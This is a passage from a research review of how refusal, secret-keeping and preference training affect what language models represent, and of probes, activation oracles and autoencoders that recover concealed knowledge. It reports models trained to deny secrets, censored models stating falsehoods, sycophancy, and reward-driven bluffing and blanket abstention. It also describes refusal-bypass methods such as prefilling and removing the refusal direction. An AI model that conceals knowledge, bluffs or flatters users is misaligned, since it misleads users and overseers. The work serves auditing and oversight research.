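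The evidence is more direct for the percentage of women in an occupation. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured how much closer each job title's vector was to words for women than to words for men. This number accounted for 46% of the variation in women's share of US occupations (on a logarithmic scale), a correlation of about 0.68, without any probe trained on the answers. When a joint analysis included both the actual share of women and people's ratings of how stereotypically female each job was, only the ratings significantly predicted the vectors' bias. A probe for this attribute may therefore be detecting a stereotype available from the job title alone.

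Converting Barenholtz's figures to correlations gives a rough idea of how much of the refusal result would remain after a comparison with static vectors. On held-out data the correlation is at least the square root of R², so the averaged word vectors in the table reached correlations of at least 0.69 to 0.81. These are about as high as most of the correlations for occupations on Gemma 2 9B, though they are for different properties. The correlations above 0.9 look harder to explain with static vectors.

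Someone with access to a model's hidden states can still often predict an answer that the model declines to give, wherever the information comes from. The evidence that each model holds a suppressed estimate of, say, a job's average IQ is much weaker. The probe may have learned from its labels how to turn ordinary associations into an IQ figure, and the model may derive a figure from those associations only when someone gets past the refusal. Fitting the same regression to static vectors of the same names would show how much the hidden states add.

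Shrivastava and Holtzman could also hold out whole groups, such as all medical jobs or all African countries. Their occupations come from a US government database that lists several kinds of nurse, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the others just by recognising that they are nurses. When Barenholtz held out entire continents, every representation, including Llama-2-7B's, predicted coordinates worse than a constant guess.

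### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Shrivastava and Holtzman connect their results to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. As evidence, *LIMA* reports that a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples gave answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of human comparisons. Only 13 of the examples contained a full or partial refusal, but the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, it responded safely to only 6.

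In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that refusal can be a shallow change. They froze every transformer layer of the base Llama-2 models and trained only the output layer, which converts the last hidden state into token scores, to imitate the chat version. On a set of harmful requests, this reduced the share of harmful responses from 66% to zero in the 7B model and from 80% to zero in the 13B model, matching the chat versions. The base models' hidden states must therefore already have contained enough information to determine when to refuse, even if, as Du and colleagues found, the refusal direction comes mainly from post-training. On school mathematics, the same method raised the 7B model's accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat model's 23.0%.

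This shows that a developer could produce these refusals without changing the internal layers, but not that Llama-2's developers did so. The output layer is also large, with about 131 million weights in the 7B model, so "shallow" describes its position more than its size.

As a claim about post-training in general, the hypothesis is too strong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that about 100 examples were enough to teach a model the expected format of an answer, but that its reasoning kept improving with thousands more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the original wording never defined "knowledge", and offer a measurable version:

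C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the shortest program found for its best score on school mathematics was about 5 million bits long. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Post-training had made the ability reachable with a much shorter program, partly because its data included training problems for the same test.

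Refusal training lengthens the shortest program that gets an answer from the model. In the three chat models that Shrivastava and Holtzman tested, a prompt was usually enough, so the added length was small. No algorithm can compute the true minimum length, so every measured length is an upper bound. A developer could therefore use this method to show that a short program recovers refused information, but never to prove that recovery requires a long one.

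Some alignment training may change what a model represents as well as what it says. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) had models describe their own hidden states for the words "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts. The aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's. The aligned model may represent race less strongly in those contexts, or its training may have made it avoid mentioning race when it wrote the descriptions. The paper reports that a separate analysis of the words' two meanings also suggested a weaker representation of race, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

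### Hidden, moved or neither

The strongest evidence that refusal training hides information comes from asking Gemma 2 9B about the average IQ of occupations. The model refused 80% of these questions, yet a probe trained on the base model and then frozen still predicted its answers well. Many other questions about countries and occupations fit the same pattern when the model refused them often. In these cases, refusal training may have hidden only a set of word associations, but an existing probe could still find them.

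No result clearly fits "moved". The possible cases are questions where the chat model's own probe worked and the base model's probe did not, but the different labels could explain why the base model's probe failed.

Many of the questions about political leaders and invented people fit neither outcome. The probes did badly on them, but the information wasn't lost in the sense used here, because the models answered once someone got past the refusal. The most likely explanation for the invented people is that there was nothing to find until the question prompted the model to make something up. For real leaders, the model may have facts that it retrieves only when asked, which a probe on a neutral sentence would miss. For instance, whether a leader has three children doesn't necessarily affect the hidden state for "This document describes" followed by the leader's name. Probing at the end of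 the question, before the model refuses, would be a fairer test.

All the questions have a single number as their answer. Developers also train models to withhold instructions for dangerous tasks, and a regression that outputs one number cannot recover a procedure with many steps. A probe might detect that a model could supply a particular ingredient or step, but only if someone knew what to look for and had labels for it.

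## Models trained to deny or misstate what they know

A model that denies having information, or confidently states something false, is harder to detect than one that refuses to answer, because a refusal shows the user that an answer is missing. Most researchers who study such models build their own so that they know exactly what the model conceals. But a secret added with a few hundred training examples may behave quite differently from one that comes out of a developer's full training.

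### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and wrongly when the name was Bob. They used 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and eight base models to make 96 "quirky" models. When the name is Bob, the models are trained to make errors that follow rules. For example, they accept the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high, and they call a city a regional capital if it is the region's largest.

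The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model's output agrees with the truth, so a probe can succeed by tracking either one, as in ARC's problem of the two reporters.

In the quirky models, the result depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while some in later layers switched to Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer l at which

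AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

An overseer could apply this rule too, since it needs only Alice's prompts. To score the probes, the researchers measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each one closed:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best probe, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, which are the scores of two last-layer probes. The floor probe was trained to predict Bob's answers and scored against the truth, while the ceiling probe was trained and tested on Alice's correct answers.

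In a harder test, meant to imitate an overseer who can check only easy questions, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each probe recovered on this test, averaged over all the base models except the largest. Mallen and colleagues mainly used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, whereas full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

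| Probe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 76 | 69 |
| Difference of averages, contrast pairs | 71 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 68 | 63 |
| Difference of averages | 68 | 57 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 59 | 55 |
| PCA, contrast pairs | 54 | 50 |
| CCS | 53 | 58 |

Six of the seven probes did worse after full fine-tuning, although the floor and ceiling hardly changed. The training method can therefore affect, at least slightly, how well probes recover knowledge that a model has been trained to deny or misstate.

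Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector without using any prompts with Bob's name. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new prompt fell from it. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the three datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests it was detecting more than the change of name.

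These results show that a model can represent the truth while it outputs something else, but the experimental design makes the truth easier for probes to recover. The same fine-tuning that taught the model Bob's errors also taught it to answer correctly for Alice, so representing the truth remained useful throughout training. The truth is also not well hidden, since anyone can get the right answer by changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the prompt.

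### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

- The Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it. The word does not appear in their training data, so they have to infer it from example hints.
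- The gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but deny knowing the user's gender.
- The side-constraint models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follow an extra instruction such as "reply in Polish", which arrives in the prompt in an encoding called Base64. They never reveal what it says.

A smaller language model served as the auditor. It received a description of the kind of secret to look for, one exchange, and the output of one elicitation method, and had to guess the secret. Some exchanges were ordinary requests, and others were direct attempts to extract the secret.

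Two methods worked best in the direct attempts. In one, the experimenter wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, the experimenter had the model write the user's next message. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and side-constraint models.

Methods that read activations helped less than the prefilled replies. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens that state makes most likely. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into features, each with a short description. Both methods did better than reading the exchange alone on the gender and side-constraint models. Every method did badly on Taboo.

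Cywiński and colleagues argue convincingly that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so the hidden states during the refusal often don't contain it. The model does need the secret to continue the words "My secret is:". On ordinary requests, where the model needs the secret to write its answer, the activation methods raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readings from the original models gave no benefit, except a small one for Llama, which could already decode some Base64.

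Prefilling worked less well on Taboo because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret English word. Asking for the word in another language noticeably improved the results.

The mix of training data also mattered a great deal. In an earlier draft of the paper, the Taboo and gender models were trained only on data related to their secrets, and the activation methods worked unrealistically well on Taboo because this narrow training had biased the hidden states towards the secret word even when the model didn't need it. Most of that success disappeared when the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat data. The architecture and the type of secret stayed the same, so this is unusually clear evidence that training data can determine how recoverable a secret is.

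### Falsehoods on censored topics

Some openly available Chinese models state falsehoods about politically sensitive subjects without researchers having to train them to do so. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied two of them, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models sometimes refuse, often give false answers, and occasionally answer correctly. The correct answers show that the models hold at least some of the information.

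The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for testing. To get reference facts, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, kept the facts that came up at least three times, and had another model verify them. This gave more than 1,500 facts.

The table shows the main results. The honesty score measures an answer's accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100, and an answer is false if it contradicts at least one reference fact.

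| Method | 32B: honesty | 32B: false answers (%) | 8B: honesty | 8B: false answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 37 | 17 | 45 |
| Writing the user's next message | 38 | 41 | 16 | 15 |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52 | 35 | 20 | 36 |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty data | 52 | 33 | 40 | 37 |
| Starting the model's reply | 53 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 55 | 23 | 26 | 58 |
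| Steering towards truthfulness | 60 | 25 | 26 | 46 |
| Plain text completion | 63 | 17 | 35 | 29 |
| Sixteen truthful examples in the prompt | 66 | 21 | 26 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 94 | 4 | 94 | 4 |

Plain text completion removes the markers that divide a chat into turns and has the model continue a document that contrasts a "censored Chinese AI" with an "unbiased AI". The prompt ends where the unbiased AI's answer begins, so the model writes that answer. Plain text completion was the only method that clearly raised honesty and reduced false answers on both models.

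Having the model write the user's next message was one of the best methods on the artificial secrets, but it lowered honesty on both. The 8B model's low rate of false answers with this method is misleading, because its completions were too short to contain many facts of any kind. A method's success on a trained secret therefore does not reliably predict its success on natural censorship.

No method eliminated false answers. On DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, plain text completion raised honesty from 15 to 83 and reduced false answers from 38% to 6%, close to the uncensored reference's 4%. On Qwen3.5-397B, it raised honesty from 27 to 76 but still left 14% of answers false. Some of these errors may occur because the model doesn't know the answer, which no elicitation method could fix.

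An overseer can also ask the same question many times. The researchers pooled ten answers per question and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from the 8B model without honesty fine-tuning and 73% with it. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the censored topics, so it could not have taught the model those facts.

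That doesn't mean the model learned to be honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing the model's ability to withhold information. (The details matter, though, since fine-tuning on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek lowered honesty.)

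### Asking the model to check itself

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could identify their own false answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing gives 50%. They left out answers that fell between the two categories.

| Who or what judges the answer | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
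| The same model, told that another model wrote it | 86 | 83 |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75 | 34 |
| The same model after honesty fine-tuning, told that another model wrote it | 80 | 86 |
| The same model after honesty fine-tuning, asked to confess | 61 | 63 |
| Linear probe | 71 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92 | 96 |

Both models could judge their own answers well when told that another model had written them. When asked to confess, the 8B model admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

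The probe was trained on pairs of identical statements, one preceded by an instruction to be accurate and the other by an instruction to be inaccurate. None of the pairs concerned censored topics, so the probe's success suggests that the models represent something about the falsity of their censored answers. However, it flagged 43% of the 32B model's truthful answers as deceptive. It did not clearly beat either model's own judgement of its answers, but it takes much less compute to run, which may be reason enough to use it.

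### Do trained secrets last?

Some elicitation results on artificial secrets are hard to trust because training a model to be honest can remove the hidden behavior and produce false confessions. When researchers rebuilt the side-constraint model on Llama 3.3 70B, it followed the encoded instruction 81% of the time and admitted to it less than 1% of the time. They then fine-tuned it to admit factual errors on unrelated questions, a method meant to encourage honesty. Afterward, the model confessed to a hidden instruction 59% of the time but followed the instruction only 8% of the time. It also confessed in 28% of the conversations that contained no hidden instruction. Many of the confessions repeated phrases from the new training data, such as that its last answer was not the truth.

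Fine-tuning on 500 examples of ordinary chat data, without any honesty training, reduced the rate at which the model followed the instruction from 82% to 8%. A Taboo model fine-tuned on 4,000 such examples said its forbidden word in 175 of 200 tests. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy the behaviour that an auditor is trying to expose, so a confession rate is meaningful only if someone also checks that the model still does what it confesses to.

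This criticism does not apply to prompting or to methods that only read activations, because neither changes the weights. It also applies less to the results on censored models, because Casademunt and colleagues scored answers against reference facts, and forgetting can't make a model produce more correct facts.

It is also not very surprising that a model forgets an inserted secret. The Taboo model had little reason to retain its secret word, because the word was new to it and did nothing to reduce its errors on later training data. A change to something the model already knew might last longer, because that knowledge is connected to much else in the model. A model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics provides some evidence for this. Fine-tuning on the same kind of chat data reduced the share of answers consistent with this belief from 77% to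 29%, a smaller drop than for the encoded instruction. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the two models had different base models and the false belief involved no concealment.

Another possible explanation is that the chat data came from a different model. Training a model to imitate unfamiliar answers requires larger changes to its weights than training it on its own answers, and nobody appears to have run the test with the model's own answers.

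### What "hidden" can mean here

General fine-tuning seems to remove the suppression in the censored models but leave the facts. Similar fine-tuning of the side-constraint model removes the behaviour that the secret was supposed to explain. This difference probably depends on how the models learned the information. The censored models must have learned the facts in earlier training and then learned to avoid stating them, whereas the secret-keeping models learned the secret and the denial in a single short run. Experiments on secret-keeping models are therefore a poor basis for predicting how long knowledge from pretraining survives.

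A Taboo model can refuse without retrieving its secret word, so a failed probe during a refusal is no evidence that the information is lost. An overseer should read the activations while the model does something that requires the word, such as writing a hint.

None of the three studies trained a probe before the deceptive fine-tuning and applied it unchanged afterwards, so their results can't fully show whether the fine-tuning hid the information or moved it. The closest test uses a different method to read out the information.

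### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that someone has already thought to ask. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's hidden states. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the experimenter adds the hidden state v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

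h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples, which included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the point where the hidden state v was taken. All the hidden states used in training came from the original model, but the researchers then applied the oracle to fine-tuned versions of that model, much as one would apply a frozen probe.

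On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier activation method. On the side-constraint models, the figures were 59% and 52%, both well below prefilling. The oracle was not retrained on the secret-keeping models, so their fine-tuning must have left some of the secret information in a form it could already read. But the secrets were added by LoRA fine-tuning, and longer training might change the hidden states more.

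Oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* raises another concern.

The 2026 paper uses Taboo models to study how fine-tuning an oracle can leave it with blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor using such an oracle could conclude that the model has no hidden knowledge of a concept because the oracle did not report any.

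### Whose knowledge is it?

The model that describes a hidden state has knowledge of its own, so its description may be correct without using the hidden state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. A describer with access to Llama 3's hidden states averaged 64%, and Llama 3 averaged the same when it saw only the input text. With a Ministral model, the scores were 61% with access to hidden states and 68% with only the text.

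The researchers then fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, so a describer could learn the attributes only from the hidden states. The describers scored zero on every attribute. They still scored zero in a version with fewer possible answers, where a linear probe averaged 25%, against 10% for guessing, so the hidden states contained information that the describers failed to read. In another test, the researchers shuffled realistic attributes among the names. The descriptions matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned, so the describer was apparently guessing from the name.

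In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test, accuracy on open models rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. Diverse training thus seems to help an oracle read facts it does not know, though not reliably. The Taboo result also suggests this, since guesses from general knowledge would hardly be right about a secret word 21% of the time.

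### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state h into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a hidden state ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

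FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, so always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Both copies first trained on summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the explanations to be true, and they often contain false claims about the input. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often correct when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

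Editing the explanations provides the best reply to the objection about borrowed knowledge. When a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention them. The explanation must have captured something that affected the answer.

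Explanations are harder to verify when they describe a suspicion the model never states. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. It wrote nothing about being tested, but the explanations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model. Such explanations appeared more often on tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. But a verbalizer that recognised the test from traces of the prompt would produce the same pattern. Steering the model's evaluation awareness changed the explanations as expected, which is better evidence that they reflect the hidden state, though not that the model acts on that state.

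Later papers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding an explanation for how well it predicts the whole range of hidden states compatible with it, instead of a single one. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this preserved the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured whether explanations surface latent knowledge, reveal that a hint misled the model, or expose a silent fabrication. All three abilities improved early in training, but some later declined, so an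 auditor can't choose a checkpoint by its reconstruction score alone.

When researchers know which property they are looking for and have labels for it, a probe usually works better than autoencoder explanations. In one experiment, small models judged whether coding agents had cheated on their tasks. A probe of the judging model's hidden states did best overall, and autoencoder explanations generally did worse than the probe but better than the model's stated verdict.

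Explanations are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. To find this problem with a probe, they would first have had to suspect that the model was guessing users' native languages.

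## Training that rewards pleasing, bluffing or undetected answers

Researchers designed the false answers or secrets in the quirky and secret-keeping models. Training can also reward false answers that nobody planned. People may prefer answers that agree with them, and a grading program may reward claims it cannot check.

### From biased labels to a biased reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how preference tuning can make a model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

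First, the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between pairs of answers, which gives each answer y a reward r(y). The fit uses only these choices, not whether the answers are true. If people choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time, the agreeing answer gets a reward about 0.5 higher.

Then the developer trains the model to earn that reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original distribution of answers, π₀. The ideal solution is

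π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

where β is the strength of the optimisation. With a reward difference of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). A model that originally agreed with false claims 30% of the time would do so 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 4. A model that originally agreed 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.7% even at β = 4, so a model that rarely wavers has some protection.

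Real answers of each kind have a range of rewards. If p is the original share of agreeing answers, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while 5% of agreeing answers have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Corrections have the higher average reward (0.5 against 0.15), and training makes agreement rarer at β = 0.5 but more common at β = 1. A developer who checks only average rewards could miss the increase in agreement.

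In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and predicted which way behaviour drifted. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level.

The theory describes only the distribution of answers. A model could represent the user's claim as false and agree anyway, or it could come to represent the claim as true whenever a user asserts it. Both would earn the same reward, so an overseer has to look inside the model to tell them apart.

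### Does the model know that the user is wrong?

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, looked for agreement that contradicts a model's own representation of the truth. They trained a truth probe on neutral prompts that ask whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The probe reads the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw hidden state. In the main test, a user confidently gives a wrong answer, and the model writes a short explanation followed by a verdict on whether the user is right. The measure is

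H = T − F

T is the probe's score for the correct answer in the neutral prompt, and F is its average score over the text the model writes under pressure. Both are standardised. A high H should indicate that the model represented the truth when asked neutrally but departed from it in its explanation. The baseline is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verdicts before the model writes anything. The table gives AUROC for detecting agreement with the user, with 5–95% intervals in brackets.

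| Model | H, all cases | Baseline, all cases | H, cases where the model "knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 (0.69–0.78) | 0.42 | 0.74 (0.68–0.80) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.45 | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) | 0.50 | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) |

H is clearly better than guessing in both columns only on Gemma. The baseline also makes H look better than it is. The baseline's AUROC of 0.45 means it ranked slightly more pairs incorrectly than correctly. Reversing its ranking would give 0.55, the same as H on Qwen, although an overseer would need labels to know to reverse it. F averages over everything the model writes, including the verdict, so H may partly detect an answer the model has already written, an advantage the baseline doesn't have.

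The test for whether a model "knows" is also weak, because it requires only that the probe accept the correct answer in the neutral prompt, not that it reject the user's answer. A probe that accepted almost everything would therefore count the model as knowing the answer in almost every case. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, and Shiromani and colleagues did not test earlier versions, so the study can't show whether preference tuning created the gap.

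### When the judgement itself shifts

A model that reasons at length before answering may start with the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied this in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It tested each model only on science exam questions that the model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. Each question came at the end of a conversation in which the user talked about personal worries or uncertainty and then suggested a wrong answer.

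To find where a model committed itself, Duszenko cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times. The importance of a sentence is

importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with it

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the accuracy of the completions by at least 50 percentage points (an importance of at least 0.5). In one example, a user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the user's answer was 5.4. It fell to −2.4 at the sentence in which the model cited the tsunami as a reason to agree.

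In an 8B Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained a sentence with an importance this large in either direction, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors mostly came about 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Linear probes distinguished them from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy across the four models. Some of that accuracy could come from vocabulary, since the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors. But the probes did better than classifiers given only the text, at least for the strongest anchors.

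These results fit a shift in the model's judgement better than concealment. If someone stopped the model after the tsunami sentence and asked for its answer, it would give the wrong one. However, that answer also depends on the text the model has just written in favour of the user's suggestion. Duszenko's probes predict the type of sentence or the ratio of the answer probabilities, not whether the user's claim is true, so the hidden states might still encode that the claim is false. Duszenko also found that sycophancy built up during the reasoning rather than being settled by the prompt. A probe at the end of the prompt, where many experimenters read the hidden state, could therefore miss the sycophancy.

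A better test would apply a truth probe to the user's claim after every sentence, in the model before and after preference tuning. If the probe still marked the claim as false when the model agreed with it, the model would be withholding its judgement. If the probe's score changed along with the answer, the judgement would have shifted in that conversation. If the tuned model also accepted the claim in a neutral prompt, and no refitted probe could find the truth there, the training would have done lasting damage. Ying and colleagues provide the nearest existing evidence. They found that ordinary truth probes detected sycophantic switches less well in chat models than in base models, but they did not follow one probe across training.

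### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the biases of human judges, but some verifiers can confirm only one of the possible verdicts. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, running the function on that input confirms the answer. No set of tests can confirm "correct", because the function may have a bug that they miss. If training rewards "correct" whenever the tests pass, it will reward a false answer when they miss a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call such an answer a bluff and work out when a model learns to give it.

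Most of their experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, and a fine-tuned 3B Qwen2.5 model. In each puzzle, the model must decide whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. It answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A checker could verify both the proof and the list, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b = 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it would correspond to "correct" in the code example. The reward was 1 for a valid proof, r for "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for an invalid list.

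The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each puzzle and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Consider an underivable puzzle and a group of n answers, of which k are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. A bluff always earns b. An attempt earns r with probability p, the model's rate of valid lists, so it earns pr on average. Subtracting the group's average reward gives

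expected advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

expected advantage of an attempt = k/n · (pr − b)

Training favors the attempts if pr/b is greater than 1 and the bluffs if it is less, whatever the mix of answers. The main model began with p = 0.77, so r had to exceed 0.78 for training to favor the attempts.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a random reward that gave r for "underivable" with probability 0.77, whether or not the list was valid. The two rewards had the same expected value at first, but only the checker's increased as the model improved. The model called 99% of underivable puzzles underivable at the start of training, and the table gives the percentage at the end.

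| pr/b at the start | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 (all runs) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 68 to 85 (four runs) | 0 to 1 (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94 and 96 | 87 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 100 |

The row for 0.95 explains the paper's title. At first, bluffs replaced honest attempts, and honesty fell as low as 6% in one run. Meanwhile, the checker improved the remaining attempts, and p rose to about 0.87, which brought pr/b above 1 before those attempts disappeared. Under the lottery, nothing pushed p up.

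The simple comparison leaves out the derivable puzzles, on which "derivable" is the right answer. Learning to give that answer there also makes the model more likely to give it elsewhere. To first order, a training step increases honesty only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on puzzles that still get both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the derivable puzzles. For the main model, 1 + κ was about 3.7 at the start. It fell below p̃r/b within 11 to 18 steps in the five runs that Bottman and Oblomkov followed closely, because the model soon answered nearly all derivable puzzles the same way. This is why runs slightly above the threshold became less honest at first and then recovered.

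Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. But a larger reward for the honest verdict does not always help. At pr/b = 3, two code models learned to call working programs buggy. The share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

A reward can also train a model to abstain on problems it can solve. When the researchers penalised wrong answers to school mathematics problems heavily but gave "I don't know" a neutral score, a 1.5B model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts. They did not probe this model, so it is unknown whether its hidden states still contained the answers.

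### What a frozen probe reads after the collapse

On Datalog, Bottman and Oblomkov did examine the collapsed models' activations. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, and it was 99% accurate. They then applied the probe unchanged to the models after reinforcement learning. The table shows five of the runs.

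| pr/b and reward | Honest answers (%) | Refitted probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, checker | 0 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 0.916 |
| 0.80, checker | 0 | 97.5 | 64.2 | 0.976 |
| 0.95, lottery | 1 | 97.9 | 72.5 | 0.987 |
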